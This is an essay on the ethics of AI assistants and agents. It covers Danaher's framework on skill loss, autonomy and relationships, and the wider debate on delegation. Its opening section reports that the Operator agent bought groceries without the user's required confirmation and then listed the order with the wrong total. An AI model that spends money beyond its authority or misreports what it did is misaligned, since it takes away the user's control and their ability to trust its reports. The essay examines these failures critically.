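# The ethics of AI assistants and advisors that act on a user's behalf

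## What changes when an assistant acts instead of advising

An AI assistant is software that helps a person with tasks in their own life, either by giving advice or by doing the tasks. The ethics of AI assistants concerns when it is wise to rely on one, what its provider (the company that builds or runs it) owes the user, and how its use affects everyone else. In much of the early work, philosophers considered programs that offered information and suggestions but left any action to a person. Since 2025, companies have also sold assistants that act on the user's behalf.

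An early grocery order shows the difference. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked Operator, an OpenAI program that works a web browser for its user, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". In his account in The Washington Post, *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he gave the program his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, which had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, ran into a $20 minimum order, and moved on to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his phone alerted him to a $31.43 purchase. The eggs were $13.19, and the rest was for delivery, service and priority fees, a tip and a bag. Operator then listed the order with the wrong total. OpenAI's rules required the program to get the user's confirmation before any significant or irreversible action,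 including purchases, and the company admitted that it had fallen short of its safeguards.

Operator made two mistakes here, picking expensive eggs and then buying them. If it could only make recommendations, the first mistake would just have irritated Fowler for a few seconds. In his other test that week, he asked Operator to look in his Comcast account for a cheaper internet plan than his current $68-a-month one, and it reported one for $13. The page showed "-$13", a discount on his current price. Fowler noticed the minus sign and asked for the full cost with taxes and fees. Operator then gave the right total and found a clause in the fine print that would raise the price by $16 after an introductory period. Misreading a discount as a price is at least as bad a mistake as choosing expensive eggs, but it did no harm because Fowler could check the result before changing plans.

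### Advisors and agents

An AI advisor recommends, and the user decides and acts. An AI moral advisor is meant to help people make better moral decisions. An AI agent plans and carries out steps itself, such as searching, messaging or buying. A human who acts on someone's behalf, such as a lawyer or an estate agent, is called a "representative" here to avoid confusion with AI agents. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Access alone doesn't give an agent that authority. For example, Operator was able to buy eggs because it had Fowler's passwords, but he hadn't typed anything that gave it permission to buy them.

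The philosopher John Danaher (2018), in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, defines a personal AI assistant as any program that can act in a goal-directed manner. The user sets a target, such as the best restaurant in the area, and the program selects the option that scores best on some metric. Danaher's own examples range from picking a film to filing taxes and paying for services, so the definition easily covers Operator. But much of his argument about how assistants affect people's lives assumes an advisor, like the software of 2018. He writes that assistants make sense of information and issue recommendations, and that we "are still the ones that ultimately choose to act" on them.

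*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind and its partners, defines an assistant as an artificial agent that people can address in ordinary language, and whose function is to work out a series of steps and carry them out for the user, in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. Its example, like Danaher's, involves a restaurant, but the assistant books a table instead of only suggesting where to eat. It asks about cuisine, place and time, looks in the user's calendar, searches the web, checks the options with the user, and then fills in and submits the booking form.

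The word "expectations" in that definition sets a stricter standard than the user's instructions, since an assistant should avoid actions that would surprise the user. One could perhaps stretch Fowler's request to cover a purchase, since he mentioned delivery, but he plainly did not expect one. Because the definition refers to an assistant's function, a program that sends an email its user never wanted is still an assistant, but a malfunctioning one. The definition is also morally neutral by design. It does not require an assistant to promote anybody's well-being, so people who disagree about how assistants ought to behave can still agree on which programs count as assistants.

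### From suggesting to acting unnoticed

The two definitions differ in degree. Danaher's assistants already pay for things, and the restaurant assistant still checks in before it books. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, a report by Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert on a 2025 symposium in Oxford, describes a spectrum from the thermostat through the robot vacuum cleaner to the self-driving car. Systems can rank high or low on it in four respects: how independently they act, how large their effects are, how complicated their goals are, and how many kinds of task they can take on.

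For someone deciding whether to trust an agent with an errand, the first of these matters most. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, measure it by how much an agent completes between the points at which its user is involved. The provider's set-up fixes that amount, so the same model can fail in different ways on the same task. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, likewise treat independence as a design decision, separate from how capable the software is. They describe five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent to something consequential. An observer can read the activity log and pull an emergency switch, and that is all. (Engineers call this property of software "autonomy". "Independence" is the safer word, because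 philosophers need "autonomy" for people.)

Seen from the user's side, four stages cover most errands:

- The assistant suggests, and the user does the rest.
- It prepares the action and waits for approval.
- It acts and reports afterwards.
- It acts, and the user does not notice.

ChatGPT's agent mode, the successor to Operator, belongs mainly at the second stage. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, it asks permission before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Operator also belonged at the second stage, but it moved to the third when it bought the eggs, although nobody had chosen that. A product's official stage is therefore a poor guide to any single action. The boundary between the third and fourth stages is even less clear, because it depends partly on whether anybody reads the report.

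Keeping every agent at the approval stage would remove much of its usefulness, which comes from the user not having to be there. Participants at the Oxford symposium made this point about rigid rules that keep a human in the loop. Fowler's experience supports it, since he listed Operator's constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. In the same column, he also reported that Operator spent his money without pausing first.

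When money is involved, consumers seem to prefer the stages before an assistant acts on its own. *AI Takes the First Step in Shopping* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a pattern of advice first, then purchase. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports that most European consumers are not yet ready to give an agent control of their money, and *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) reports that about one consumer in ten trusts an agent to complete a transaction without approval.

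In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, using 45 scenarios from nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional work. The researchers conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep some involvement, oversight or the final say. Their own count only weakly supports the claim about oversight and the final say. Among the written answers they could classify, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result (an answer could do both), but only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or the final decision. People may take the final say for granted and not think to mention it. If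 so, it would be risky for an agent's designers to overlook that expectation.

### The phone contract

Buying eggs is a small matter and takes few steps. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes a richer hypothetical case, in which an assistant is asked to "get me a better mobile phone contract" and carries the task through to the end.

| Step | What the agent does | What an advisor would have left to the user |
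|---|---|---|
| Gather offers | Retrieves a list of contracts from a price-comparison site | Very little, beyond the option of looking elsewhere |
| Choose | Selects the best contract | The decision, and with it the meaning of "better" |
| Authorise the switch | Accepts the new contract in the user's name | Reading the terms and agreeing to them |
| Cancel the old contract | Ends the agreement with the old network | Giving notice, or having second thoughts |
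| Move money | Arranges payment of the cancellation fees from the user's bank account | Seeing the sum and paying it |

When a user asks for a better phone contract, an advisor and an agent start with the same job but differ at the second step. "Better" might mean cheaper, more data, or a signal in the user's kitchen. An advisor can list one contract of each kind and let the user choose, but an agent has to decide which meaning to act on or stop and ask. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues see a trade-off in how much an assistant should find out before it acts, because asking too few questions risks serious mistakes and asking too many removes the convenience that made the user delegate.

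From the third step on, the agent changes the user's position towards other people. The user has a new contract with one company, has broken one with another, and has less money in the bank. Mistakes also carry over into later steps. If the agent misreads a minus sign while gathering offers, as Operator did, it then chooses the wrong contract, signs it, cancels a good one and pays a cancellation fee. It carries out each of these later steps correctly, but the plan is wrong. If an advisor had made the same mistake, it would have reached the user at the second step and very likely gone no further.

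Asking for approval helps, but a lot depends on what the approval covers. A user who taps "yes" to a cheaper contract may not know about the cancellation fee. One tap may approve three of the five steps, or only one.

### What the user hands over

Danaher describes using an assistant as cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do mental work that people would otherwise do themselves. People offload when they write a shopping list or add up a bill on paper. The tool reduces the work and also changes what remains. Someone adding on paper no longer has to keep the figures in their head, but does have to set them out in columns. Offloading describes the first two steps of the phone contract well, but fits the other three less well. Clicking "accept" takes little mental effort, but an agent that does it for the user takes over the power to commit them.

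Whether offloading a task is a loss depends on what the task was worth to the person who gave it up. Danaher uses his bank's software to sort his spending and suggest savings. He now saves more each month and has stopped trying to keep track in his head. Budgeting had only instrumental value for him, meaning he valued it for its results, and the software gets better results than he did. But reading philosophy and thinking it over has intrinsic value for him, meaning he values doing it himself, so a program that did it for him would remove the part he cares about. People differ in which tasks they value this way, so someone who enjoys hunting for a bargain loses something by using the phone-contract agent that Danaher probably would not.

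An assistant also shapes the decisions it leaves to the user by how it selects, orders and presents the options, which is known as choice architecture. A price-comparison site that puts a sponsored contract at the top of the page and the cheapest one three screens down will sell more of the sponsored contract, even though users can still choose the other. Danaher notes that users of an assistant choose from the options it provides. They may never see any options when an agent chooses for them.

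How much this matters depends on what makes a choice one's own. Personal autonomy means directing one's own life, and Danaher borrows an account of it from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who set three conditions in 1986. The first is rationality, which means the choice must rest on reasons the chooser can understand. A customer in a phone shop meets this condition if she takes the larger plan because she travels a lot and needs the data, but not if she signs whatever the shop assistant puts in front of her. The second is optionality, an adequate range of valuable options, which a villager lacks if only one network has a signal where he lives. The third is independence, or freedom from coercion and manipulation, which a salesman violates when he invents a deadline to get a signature before closing time. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin also look for consistency between what a person wants and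 what that person wants to want. A customer who signs up for unlimited video while wishing he watched less of it lacks that consistency, even if the salesman is honest.

### What people use agents for

People have so far used agents mostly for programming and office work. The best figures are for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, found that its weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Over a four-week period, fewer than 1% of active users with personal accounts had used it, against 17.3% of those with organisational accounts. They used it mostly to write, check and repair software, but also to draft documents and analyse data. A smaller group used it for personal tasks involving hobbies, money and education. The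 1% understates how many people have had an assistant do something for them, because ordinary ChatGPT also used an outside tool, such as a web browser, in 21.9% of its turns. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where programming accounted for 58% of the text processed. Products for errands on the web include OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus, all of which *FP-Agent* (2026) tested. Growth continued into the autumn. Hale (2026), in *The EU’s next chapter in AI is agentic*, relays OpenAI's finding that agent use is rising across Europe, though it trails other markets. The share of American adults who use AI of any kind at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman, in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*.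 The habit of consulting an assistant is therefore spreading fast, but few people yet use agents for personal errands such as changing a phone contract.

### Where the frameworks part

Suppose the phone-contract agent works well and its user relies on it for ten years. The user's own skills will tend to decline through disuse (degeneration), and the decline hurts most when the user loses access to the assistant and has to manage alone (decoupling). Danaher weighs such losses against the benefits, task by task. Others worry about losing abilities, such as moral judgement, that they think no one should trade away.

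Raz's conditions for autonomy apply to choices, and the user in this case made only one, a decade ago, when he told the agent to find him something better. That choice may not cover the contract he has today.

An agent may also have to choose whom to serve, for example if its provider earns a commission from one of the networks. On one view, the agent owes its user loyalty, so when interests conflict it should act for the user rather than the provider or a seller. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues hold instead that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. This position is known as four-way alignment because it counts the assistant itself as the fourth party.

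If an agent cancels the wrong contract, someone has to be able to stop it, and someone has to take responsibility for the cost. Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents in which interactions between people and AI systems broke down, and the users could not always stop the system or take responsibility for the outcome.

The user is seldom the only person involved. A courier brought Fowler his eggs. Staff at the old network may have to answer the agent's messages, and the next customer in the queue may have no agent. None of these people agreed to deal with a machine, and a framework that considers only the user and the assistant offers little guidance on what they are owed.

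## Danaher's framework for personal AI assistants

Some tasks are fine to give to other people and some are not, and Danaher looks for similar distinctions among the tasks people give to AI assistants. An accountant does his tax returns, and he sees no harm in that if the accountant does the work willingly and for fair pay. But a best man who pays somebody to write his wedding speech has missed the point of being asked, even if the speech is better for it. Danaher considers three objections, from the broadest to the narrowest: that assistants weaken their users' minds, undermine their autonomy, and spoil their relationships with other people. He thinks none of them is strong enough to rule out AI assistants, though each gives users reason to hold back in some cases.

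### Tools that change the task

Danaher assumes that people think with their surroundings as well as with their brains. Cognitive scientists call this situated or embodied cognition, and he adopts it as a useful model without trying to prove it. On this view, AI assistants are a new kind of cognitive artifact, a tool that helps with a mental task, as maps, notebooks and rulers do. The psychologist Donald Norman looks at such tools on two levels. For example, at the system level, a driver with a satnav finds an unfamiliar address faster than she would alone. At the personal level, she has stopped planning a route and now listens for the next turn. The improvement at the system level is therefore weak evidence about whether her own abilities have improved.

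The change also affects other tasks. Once people could calculate on paper, they could attempt mathematics that nobody could do in their head. Danaher therefore asks how a tool changes someone's cognitive ecology, the whole environment of tasks, tools and habits in which that person thinks.

Danaher rejects a common reply to such worries, which draws on Plato's *Phaedrus*. In that dialogue, Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories and make them seem wise when they have merely read a lot. Defenders of new technology argue that he was wrong about writing, so today's critics are wrong about AI. Danaher responds that writing and AI assistants may change a person's cognitive ecology in quite different ways, so the critics' particular complaints deserve an answer. Socrates also looks foolish only in hindsight, because we now know how much people gained from preserving ideas and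 criticising them across centuries. Nobody has that hindsight about AI assistants. One could add that Socrates was probably right about the loss, since few people today could recite an epic from memory. His mistake was to consider only the loss, and Danaher has much the same complaint about a modern critic, Nicholas Carr.

### Whitehead's cavalry and Carr's pilots

The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations that people can perform without thinking. He compared thoughts to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and should be saved for decisive moments. Danaher turns this into an argument for AI assistants. Mental effort is limited, and people who spend it on trivial matters have less for important ones. Assistants take over some of the trivial work, so it would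 be good to give them more of it.

In *All Can Be Lost* (2013) and his book *The Glass Cage* (2014), the American writer Nicholas Carr disputes the idea that saving effort leads to better thinking. Danaher, writing about the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2015, identified two problems with that idea. People freed from trivial matters by software may just turn to other trivial matters, and software may also take over matters that aren't trivial. The second problem has grown since then, as assistants now draft essays as well as sort bank transactions.

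Carr's own, more serious charge is that automation wears down the abilities Whitehead hoped to spare, because skills decay when people stop using them. His most frightening example is a commuter plane that nearly stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. The autopilot disconnected, the captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and 50 people died. Carr reports that a pilot holds the controls for about three minutes on a typical passenger flight. The official investigators blamed pilot error. Carr himself connects the crash with automation, though several aviation experts he cites share the general worry. He also accepts that autopilots have made flying safer overall.

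Carr supports the charge with a finding from the psychology of memory known as the generation effect. People remember words better when they have to come up with them than when they read them. For example, someone studying a list of opposites is more likely to remember "COLD" after completing "HOT: C___" than after reading "HOT: COLD". Later studies found the same effect in understanding and problem solving. Danaher states the corollary that Carr relies on, which is that if mental effort builds memory and understanding, a tool that removes the effort will reduce them.

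### The puzzle experiment

The main evidence for the corollary comes from a laboratory in Utrecht. *Does context sensitivity in the interface help?*, by van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, describes a 2004 experiment in which thirty people were asked to solve a disguised version of Missionaries and Cannibals, an old river-crossing puzzle. Players had to move five blue and five yellow balls from one box to another in a dish that held three. Blue balls could not outnumber yellow ones in the dish or in either box, unless there were no yellow ones there. The researchers used balls because they wanted players to have to learn the rules, and everyone already knows that cannibals eat people.

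Half the players had on-screen arrows that turned grey whenever a move would break a rule. The other half had arrows that always looked the same, and when they made an illegal move, the program showed an error message and then undid it. Both groups could look up the rules. The grey arrows were therefore a modest form of help, since they showed players which moves were legal but not which were good.

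Each person played nine rounds, with a ten-minute distraction task after the sixth. The two groups did not differ significantly in time or number of moves at any stage, although the researchers had expected the assisted players to start faster and then fall behind. The groups did differ in how they played and what they understood. A companion paper, *Can more help be worse?* (2004), reports that every unassisted player could identify the central rule about blue and yellow balls, while two in five of the assisted players could not, although they had been obeying it for nine rounds. Eight months later, seven people from each group returned and played without help.

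| Measure | With greyed-out moves | Without help |
|---|---|---|
| Average dead ends reached in the last three rounds | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Players who knew the central rule | 60% | 100% |
| Average time to first solution, eight months later | 778 seconds | 432 seconds |
| Average number of related puzzles solved, eight months later | 1.4 | 4.1 |

A dead end here is a position from which a player can only go back. The related puzzle was the original Missionaries and Cannibals, with three of each. After the returning players had solved the ball puzzle once, both groups did equally well at it.

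Carr's retelling of the experiment gives the assisted players an early lead, which the 2004 papers did not find. Danaher repeats the early lead and also mixes up the groups. He describes the assisted players second and then says the second group eventually won, which would be evidence for Whitehead. He also cites the wrong paper for the puzzle, the 2006 *The paradox of the assisted user*, in which van Nimwegen and other colleagues had people use a conference-planning program instead. People without on-screen help again planned more and found smarter solutions. These slips do not damage Danaher's reasoning, because it follows the correct result.

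The evidence is rather weak for how heavily Carr relies on it. The difference in dead ends narrowly missed statistical significance, and the difference in retest times is significant only if one assumes beforehand which group will be faster, as the researchers did. They called the work a pilot study with abstract material. *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving* (2005), their follow-up with 32 students, again found no difference in speed or correctness, but unassisted players again knew more of the crucial rules, averaging 1.95 out of 3 against 1.0 for assisted players. Telling some players in that study to plan carefully reduced wasted moves among the unassisted players but made no difference to the assisted ones, so telling people to pay attention may not undo the effect of the help.

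A bigger difficulty is that the experiments tested learning. The players all started without the skill, and those who had help learned less of it. This was not degeneration, because nobody lost an ability they already had. The results apply more directly to a teenager who has never compared phone contracts than to her father, who did it for twenty years and then stopped. The study of accountants that Carr describes is closer to ordinary life. Australian researchers tested staff at three international firms, two of which used software that proposed the risks to include in an audit. Staff at the third firm, who had to pick the risks from a list themselves, understood risk better. But the firms may also have differed in their hiring and training.

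### When a lost skill matters

Danaher accepts that people who rely on AI assistants will probably get worse at the tasks they hand over, but he denies that this is enough for a general objection to the assistants. He thinks a critic must show either that the decline spreads beyond the task, or that it affects an ability so valuable in itself that life would be much worse without it. Neither is true of the budgeting software he uses. He had tried and failed several times to keep a budget, he found it mind-numbing, and nobody pays him for it or relies on his guidance.

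Carr's best argument that the decline spreads is about attention. The psychologist Clifford Nass found that people who live and work among constant distractions are less able to focus when they need to. If the internet has already weakened people's concentration, AI assistants might add to the damage until their users can no longer think deeply about anything. Danaher finds this version more challenging. But Nass's research is about distraction, which an assistant need not add to and might well reduce, for example by holding back unimportant messages until the evening.

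Danaher also thinks that Carr overlooks people who already have too much on their minds. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that someone short of money, food or time concentrates on the shortage and has less attention for everything else. Danaher cites a study that linked a low income with a deficit of up to 15 IQ points. An assistant that kept track of bills and deadlines could free some of that person's attention. This is Whitehead's argument again, and it still depends on people putting the freed attention to good use. That seems a safer assumption here than in general, since someone who is behind on the rent has urgent problems to deal with.

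If a task matters only for its results, the one problem Danaher sees is decoupling, or being disconnected from the assistant. Whether to prepare for it depends on how likely it is and how bad it would be. He considers total disconnection rare, so people may waste effort keeping up skills they will never need. Following the philosopher Richard Heersmink, he adds that society may reward people for being good with the tools, in which case people who give them up would lose those rewards.

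There are two reasons to take decoupling more seriously than this. First, *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations*, another study of on-screen help, found that people who switched from a guided interface to an unguided one did worse than those in any other combination. Second, software often hands back control at a bad moment. In the Buffalo crash, the autopilot disconnected when the plane was about to stall, which is when the captain most needed to fly well. Lisanne Bainbridge, an engineering psychologist whom Carr cites, described the general pattern in 1983. Designers reduce people to watching a machine, and the watchers lose both concentration and skill but still have to step in when something goes wrong. We therefore can't judge how much harm a failure will do by how rarely it happens.

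A lost skill can also matter while the assistant is working, because the user may need that skill to catch its mistakes. Fowler caught Operator's misreading of the internet discount because he could read a price list himself. Carr describes radiologists who look less carefully at the parts of a mammogram that their software hasn't highlighted, and sometimes miss an early tumour. Danaher's two conditions leave out this use of a skill. Reading a price list is not a general ability of the kind he asks for, and few people would call it valuable in itself.

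### Shaped choices

The second objection is that AI assistants threaten the autonomy and responsibility people need to live happy and meaningful lives. Danaher agrees that people need both, and he finds two ways that assistants might threaten them. The first is that software can break the link between what people choose and what happens. For example, if he proudly tells his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot vacuum cleaner did it, he can take credit for little more than buying the robot. Danaher doesn't mind this in the case of vacuuming, because it leaves him free for things he cares about more.

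The second threat is that assistants shape the choices that people still make, and Danaher responds to three critics on this point. One is David Krakauer, a scientist who was president of the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Krakauer praises many tools that help people to remember and search before he turns to recommendation apps (Santa Fe Institute, *What kind of human-AI hybrid do we wish to become?*, 2016). He distinguishes complementary tools from competitive ones. An abacus is complementary because skilled users learn to picture it and can still do the sums when it is taken away. A calculator is competitive because its users are no better at arithmetic without it than they were before. Krakauer thinks AI assistants are more like calculators, and he compares their users to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who ate the lotus and lost all wish to go home.

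Evgeny Morozov, a technology writer, worries about limits that people don't notice. He imagines a phone that alerts its owner whenever she is about to do something unhealthy or unwise. She doesn't need to know why, because the software has already determined that. She ends up following instructions inside what Morozov calls "invisible barbed wire", while still believing she can go wherever she likes.

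The legal scholar Karen Yeung describes how this could work. A nudge makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others, as when a canteen puts the fruit at eye level. The canteen has to use the same shelves for everybody, but an AI assistant can use what Yeung calls a hypernudge, rearranging the options for each user and continuing to rearrange them as it learns what works.

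Danaher answers these critics by going through Raz's three conditions for autonomy. The first is that people must act on reasons they understand, and critics worry that AI systems often produce recommendations in ways nobody can follow. Danaher replies that someone who gets ten film suggestions still has to think about which to watch, and someone who accepts a single suggestion still understands their own reasons for trusting the assistant. He sees a serious problem only when people defer without thinking. The reply is a good one as long as the reasons for trust stay good. A patient can sensibly take a drug without understanding its chemistry, but she would want to know if the manufacturer had started paying her doctor, because that would weaken her reason to trust the prescription.

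Danaher thinks AI assistants may help give people an adequate range of options. There are more films, books and songs than anyone could consider. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argues that too many options leave people stuck and full of regret, though Danaher notes that the evidence is mixed. An assistant can reduce the options to a number its user can handle. Danaher also hopes that by learning a user's preferences, it can bring everyday choices into line with what that person wants to want. This seems optimistic, because software learns mostly from what people pick, and a man who wishes he watched fewer videos still picks videos. An assistant that relies on his habits will find him more of them, unless it also asks what he would like to change.

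Independence is the hardest condition for Danaher. He expects outright coercion to be rare and easy to spot, such as a health app that threatens higher insurance premiums. Manipulation is subtler, and he makes several points to keep it in proportion:

- Nobody has ever formed their preferences alone, and no way of presenting options is neutral.
- Churches and states have long had enormous influence over people's choices. The Church's hold on ordinary Europeans lasted for centuries and was probably worse.
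- When a few well-known companies control the technology, it is easier to hold someone responsible. Danaher's example is the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica and its use of Facebook data to influence voters.
- People can often choose a smaller, more specialised assistant.
- Hypernudges differ from ordinary nudges only in degree, and tend towards serving the user's own earlier preferences.

Danaher's comparison with the Church is less reassuring than he intends, because people spent several centuries freeing themselves from the Church's control. Personalisation is not evidence against manipulation either. If an app's data show that a user spends more when she is tired, it can show her its most expensive suggestions at eleven at night, and they will still fit her past behaviour. Facebook had to account for its conduct only after journalists exposed what had happened. Hypernudges are harder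 to expose, because each user sees a different arrangement of options and has nothing to compare it with.

Danaher concedes that individuals can't protect themselves against someone who hijacks such a system, and that this calls for regulation, which he leaves to others. But he warns against treating users as helpless. Nobody forces people to use an AI assistant, and each person is the best judge of whether a choice has made them happy, so they can ignore its advice or stop using it. This is his weakest reply to Krakauer, because people can be excellent judges of their own happiness and still not know from that whether they are directing their own lives. The sailors on the island were happy and would have told Odysseus that the lotus was a good choice, which is why the story is frightening.

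Danaher advises users to consider how many options there are and who built the assistant. Someone choosing between two electricity suppliers hardly needs help, and should avoid an app from a company whose motives she finds abhorrent. She has little to fear from using an app to choose among millions of songs if she has no objection to the company behind it. If there are too many options and she also distrusts the company, Danaher leaves the decision to her judgement.

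### Messages to people one loves

Danaher's reply to Carr allows that some ability might be so valuable in itself that people should not risk losing it. He looks for such an ability in close relationships, drawing on the philosopher Evan Selinger's criticism of apps that send affectionate messages for their users. Romantimatic reminded people to text their partners and supplied ready-made messages. BroApp, which may have been a joke, texted a man's partner so that he could spend more time with his friends.

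Selinger's first objection is that such apps are deceptive. Partners commit to being honest with each other, and BroApp treats that commitment as an obstacle. A man who sends his partner "I miss you" ought to be missing her. If he is in the pub and the app chose the words and the timing, he is misleading her about what he is thinking and feeling.

Danaher answers that a white lie can sometimes help a relationship, and that deception requires an intention to mislead, which automation alone does not involve. Suppose he dictates some affectionate messages on Monday and asks his phone to send them to his partner at three random times that week. He means every word, and the software does only what he told it. In his view, this isn't necessarily deceptive.

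Danaher shows that the words can be sincere, but their random timing may not be. If the messages arrived at noon every day, his partner would soon guess that he had scheduled them, and would probably enjoy them less. Random times make it look as though he has just thought of her. He may not intend that impression, but much of the effect depends on it.

Selinger's other objection is that some messages are valuable because the sender is thinking about the other person at that moment and chooses to say so. An automated message cannot have that value, even if every word is true and the recipient knows how it was sent. Danaher takes this objection more seriously than the one about deception. He calls it as close to an objection in principle as one is likely to get, because taking over mental effort is what AI assistants are for.

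Danaher answers the objection by limiting its range. Nobody values the arithmetic of splitting a restaurant bill for its own sake. When his partner asks him to text her after a long journey, she wants to know that he has arrived safely, and it makes no difference whether he was thinking of her when the message was sent. Cases that mix both kinds of value are harder. If she says "I love you" across the table, a text message three hours later is not an adequate reply. On another day, it may matter both that he means the words and that they cheer her up. For such cases, he suggests that people use the assistant some of the time and make sure that they also do the task themselves. They must therefore keep the ability to do it, and he thinks Carr's warning about lost abilities is strongest here.

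### The paradox of internal automaticity

Danaher challenges his critics with what he calls the paradox of internal automaticity. People learning to drive have to concentrate on every movement, but with enough practice the movements become automatic. Psychologists call this automaticity, and Carr writes about it sympathetically. But a habit bypasses conscious attention just as an app does. If a message from an app is worth less because nobody was thinking when it was sent, an absent-minded "love you too" should be worth less for the same reason. Danaher considers three ways to deal with this paradox.

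Critics could accept the comparison and object to thoughtlessness wherever it occurs. AI assistants would then be bad to the extent that they encourage it. This position is consistent, but it makes AI assistants just one cause of an old problem.

Critics could also argue that people control their own habits, while companies control the apps. Danaher is not sure how far this is true, because people pick up many habits from their surroundings. In a hierarchical society, for example, they learn to defer automatically to those above them, and this habit helps maintain the hierarchy.

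Critics could instead trust habits because they are old. Habits have deep biological and cultural roots, and they let people learn with little effort. Danaher replies that this will not satisfy anyone who wants a reason to treat what is old as better. He thinks the paradox weakens the critics' objections without defeating them, since people already live with much of what the critics fear.

Bauer and Dubljević, in *AI Assistants and the Paradox of Internal Automaticity* (2019), reject the comparison. They argue that people need a great deal of internal automaticity to have a sense of autonomy, which makes this automaticity ethically good, and that the same does not hold for automation outside the person. This is plausible, since a driver who had to think about every clutch movement could hardly think about where she wanted to go. Her habits are also hers in a way that an app is not, because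 she built them by practising, she can retrain herself if she notices that she brakes too late, and no company can change them overnight with an update.

Danaher's example of deference shows that some habits are bad for autonomy, but Bauer and Dubljević can accept this without giving up their claim about other habits. His budgeting software is a harder case for them. It took over a dull routine and left him better able to do what he wanted with his money, much as a good habit would have. The strongest remaining difference between the software and a habit is control, and how much that matters depends on what the bank does with the software.

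### The three principles

Danaher ends with three principles, each of which weighs a risk against a reward:

- If a task matters mainly for its results and the user is unlikely to lose access to the assistant, some decline in ability may be no problem. If the task matters mainly for its own sake, or the risk of decoupling is high, the user should keep up the ability.
- Users should remember that AI assistants can separate choices from results and can shape the options. They should be as discerning about assistants as they are about other influences on their choices, without assuming that assistants are uniquely dangerous or that users are powerless. Where there are a great many options, having an assistant narrow them down may increase autonomy.
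- Where the value of an action towards another person comes from conscious attention, people should not leave it to an assistant. Where the value comes from the content or the effect, an assistant may help, provided that its user does not deceive or mislead anyone.

The first principle is stricter than the rule Danaher gives earlier in the article, where he advises against using an assistant only when three conditions all hold: the task is valuable in itself, the decline is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. The two are compatible if the earlier rule is read as advice about when to avoid assistants entirely, and the first principle as advice about which skills to maintain. Few tasks are so valuable that people should never use an assistant for them, but people should stay in practice at many more.

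Buying a birthday present for one's mother shows how the principles work and where they stop giving guidance. Most people find searching the shops a chore, so they lose little if an assistant does it. A filter is useful because there are thousands of possible presents, but the company behind the assistant may earn money from some of them. Part of the present's value also comes from the giver having thought about what she would like. The principles cover all of these considerations but do not rank them. Danaher wants users to weigh them because people find different things rewarding, though he thinks social norms matter too.

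### The limits Danaher set

Danaher calls the framework a first draft. It covers only people's use of AI assistants in their own lives, not use by governments, armies and businesses. He also sets aside privacy, bias, fairness and public accountability, which he associates with public and commercial uses. The article therefore focuses on what a user should do, and other people appear in it mainly as the user's partner or friends.

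He also leaves aside assistants that help with moral decisions. In a footnote, he says he has discussed them elsewhere and expects them to raise much the same issues as using technology to improve people's moral decision-making. He adds that his points about degeneration, autonomy and relationships will be relevant to them.

The framework's most important restriction is its assumption that users still decide whether to act, which Danaher presents as true only "at the moment". This assumption explains why he can cover the robot vacuum cleaner in a single paragraph and spend most of his discussion of autonomy on how assistants present options. It did not hold when Operator bought the eggs. The veto that Danaher recommends to users did not help Fowler, because Operator had already spent the money.

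## AI moral advisors and coaches

Danaher excluded assistants that help with moral decisions from his analysis. His principles seem to weigh against handing these decisions over to software, since most people care about working out for themselves what is right more than they care about doing their own budgeting. Several philosophers argue that AI advice could still make people better at working out what is right, but they disagree about whether the software should offer answers at all.

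### Advice from one's own principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) think people fall short of their own moral standards in three ways. First, people lack the relevant facts or the time to use them. Someone who wants to recycle a coffee cup before catching a train, for example, may not have time to find out what the cup is made of and where the rubbish in the nearest bin ends up. Second, their judgement slips, as when racist intuitions distort the views of someone who believes in equality. Third, they sometimes judge well but still behave badly, for reasons such as low blood sugar, which one study linked to aggression between spouses.

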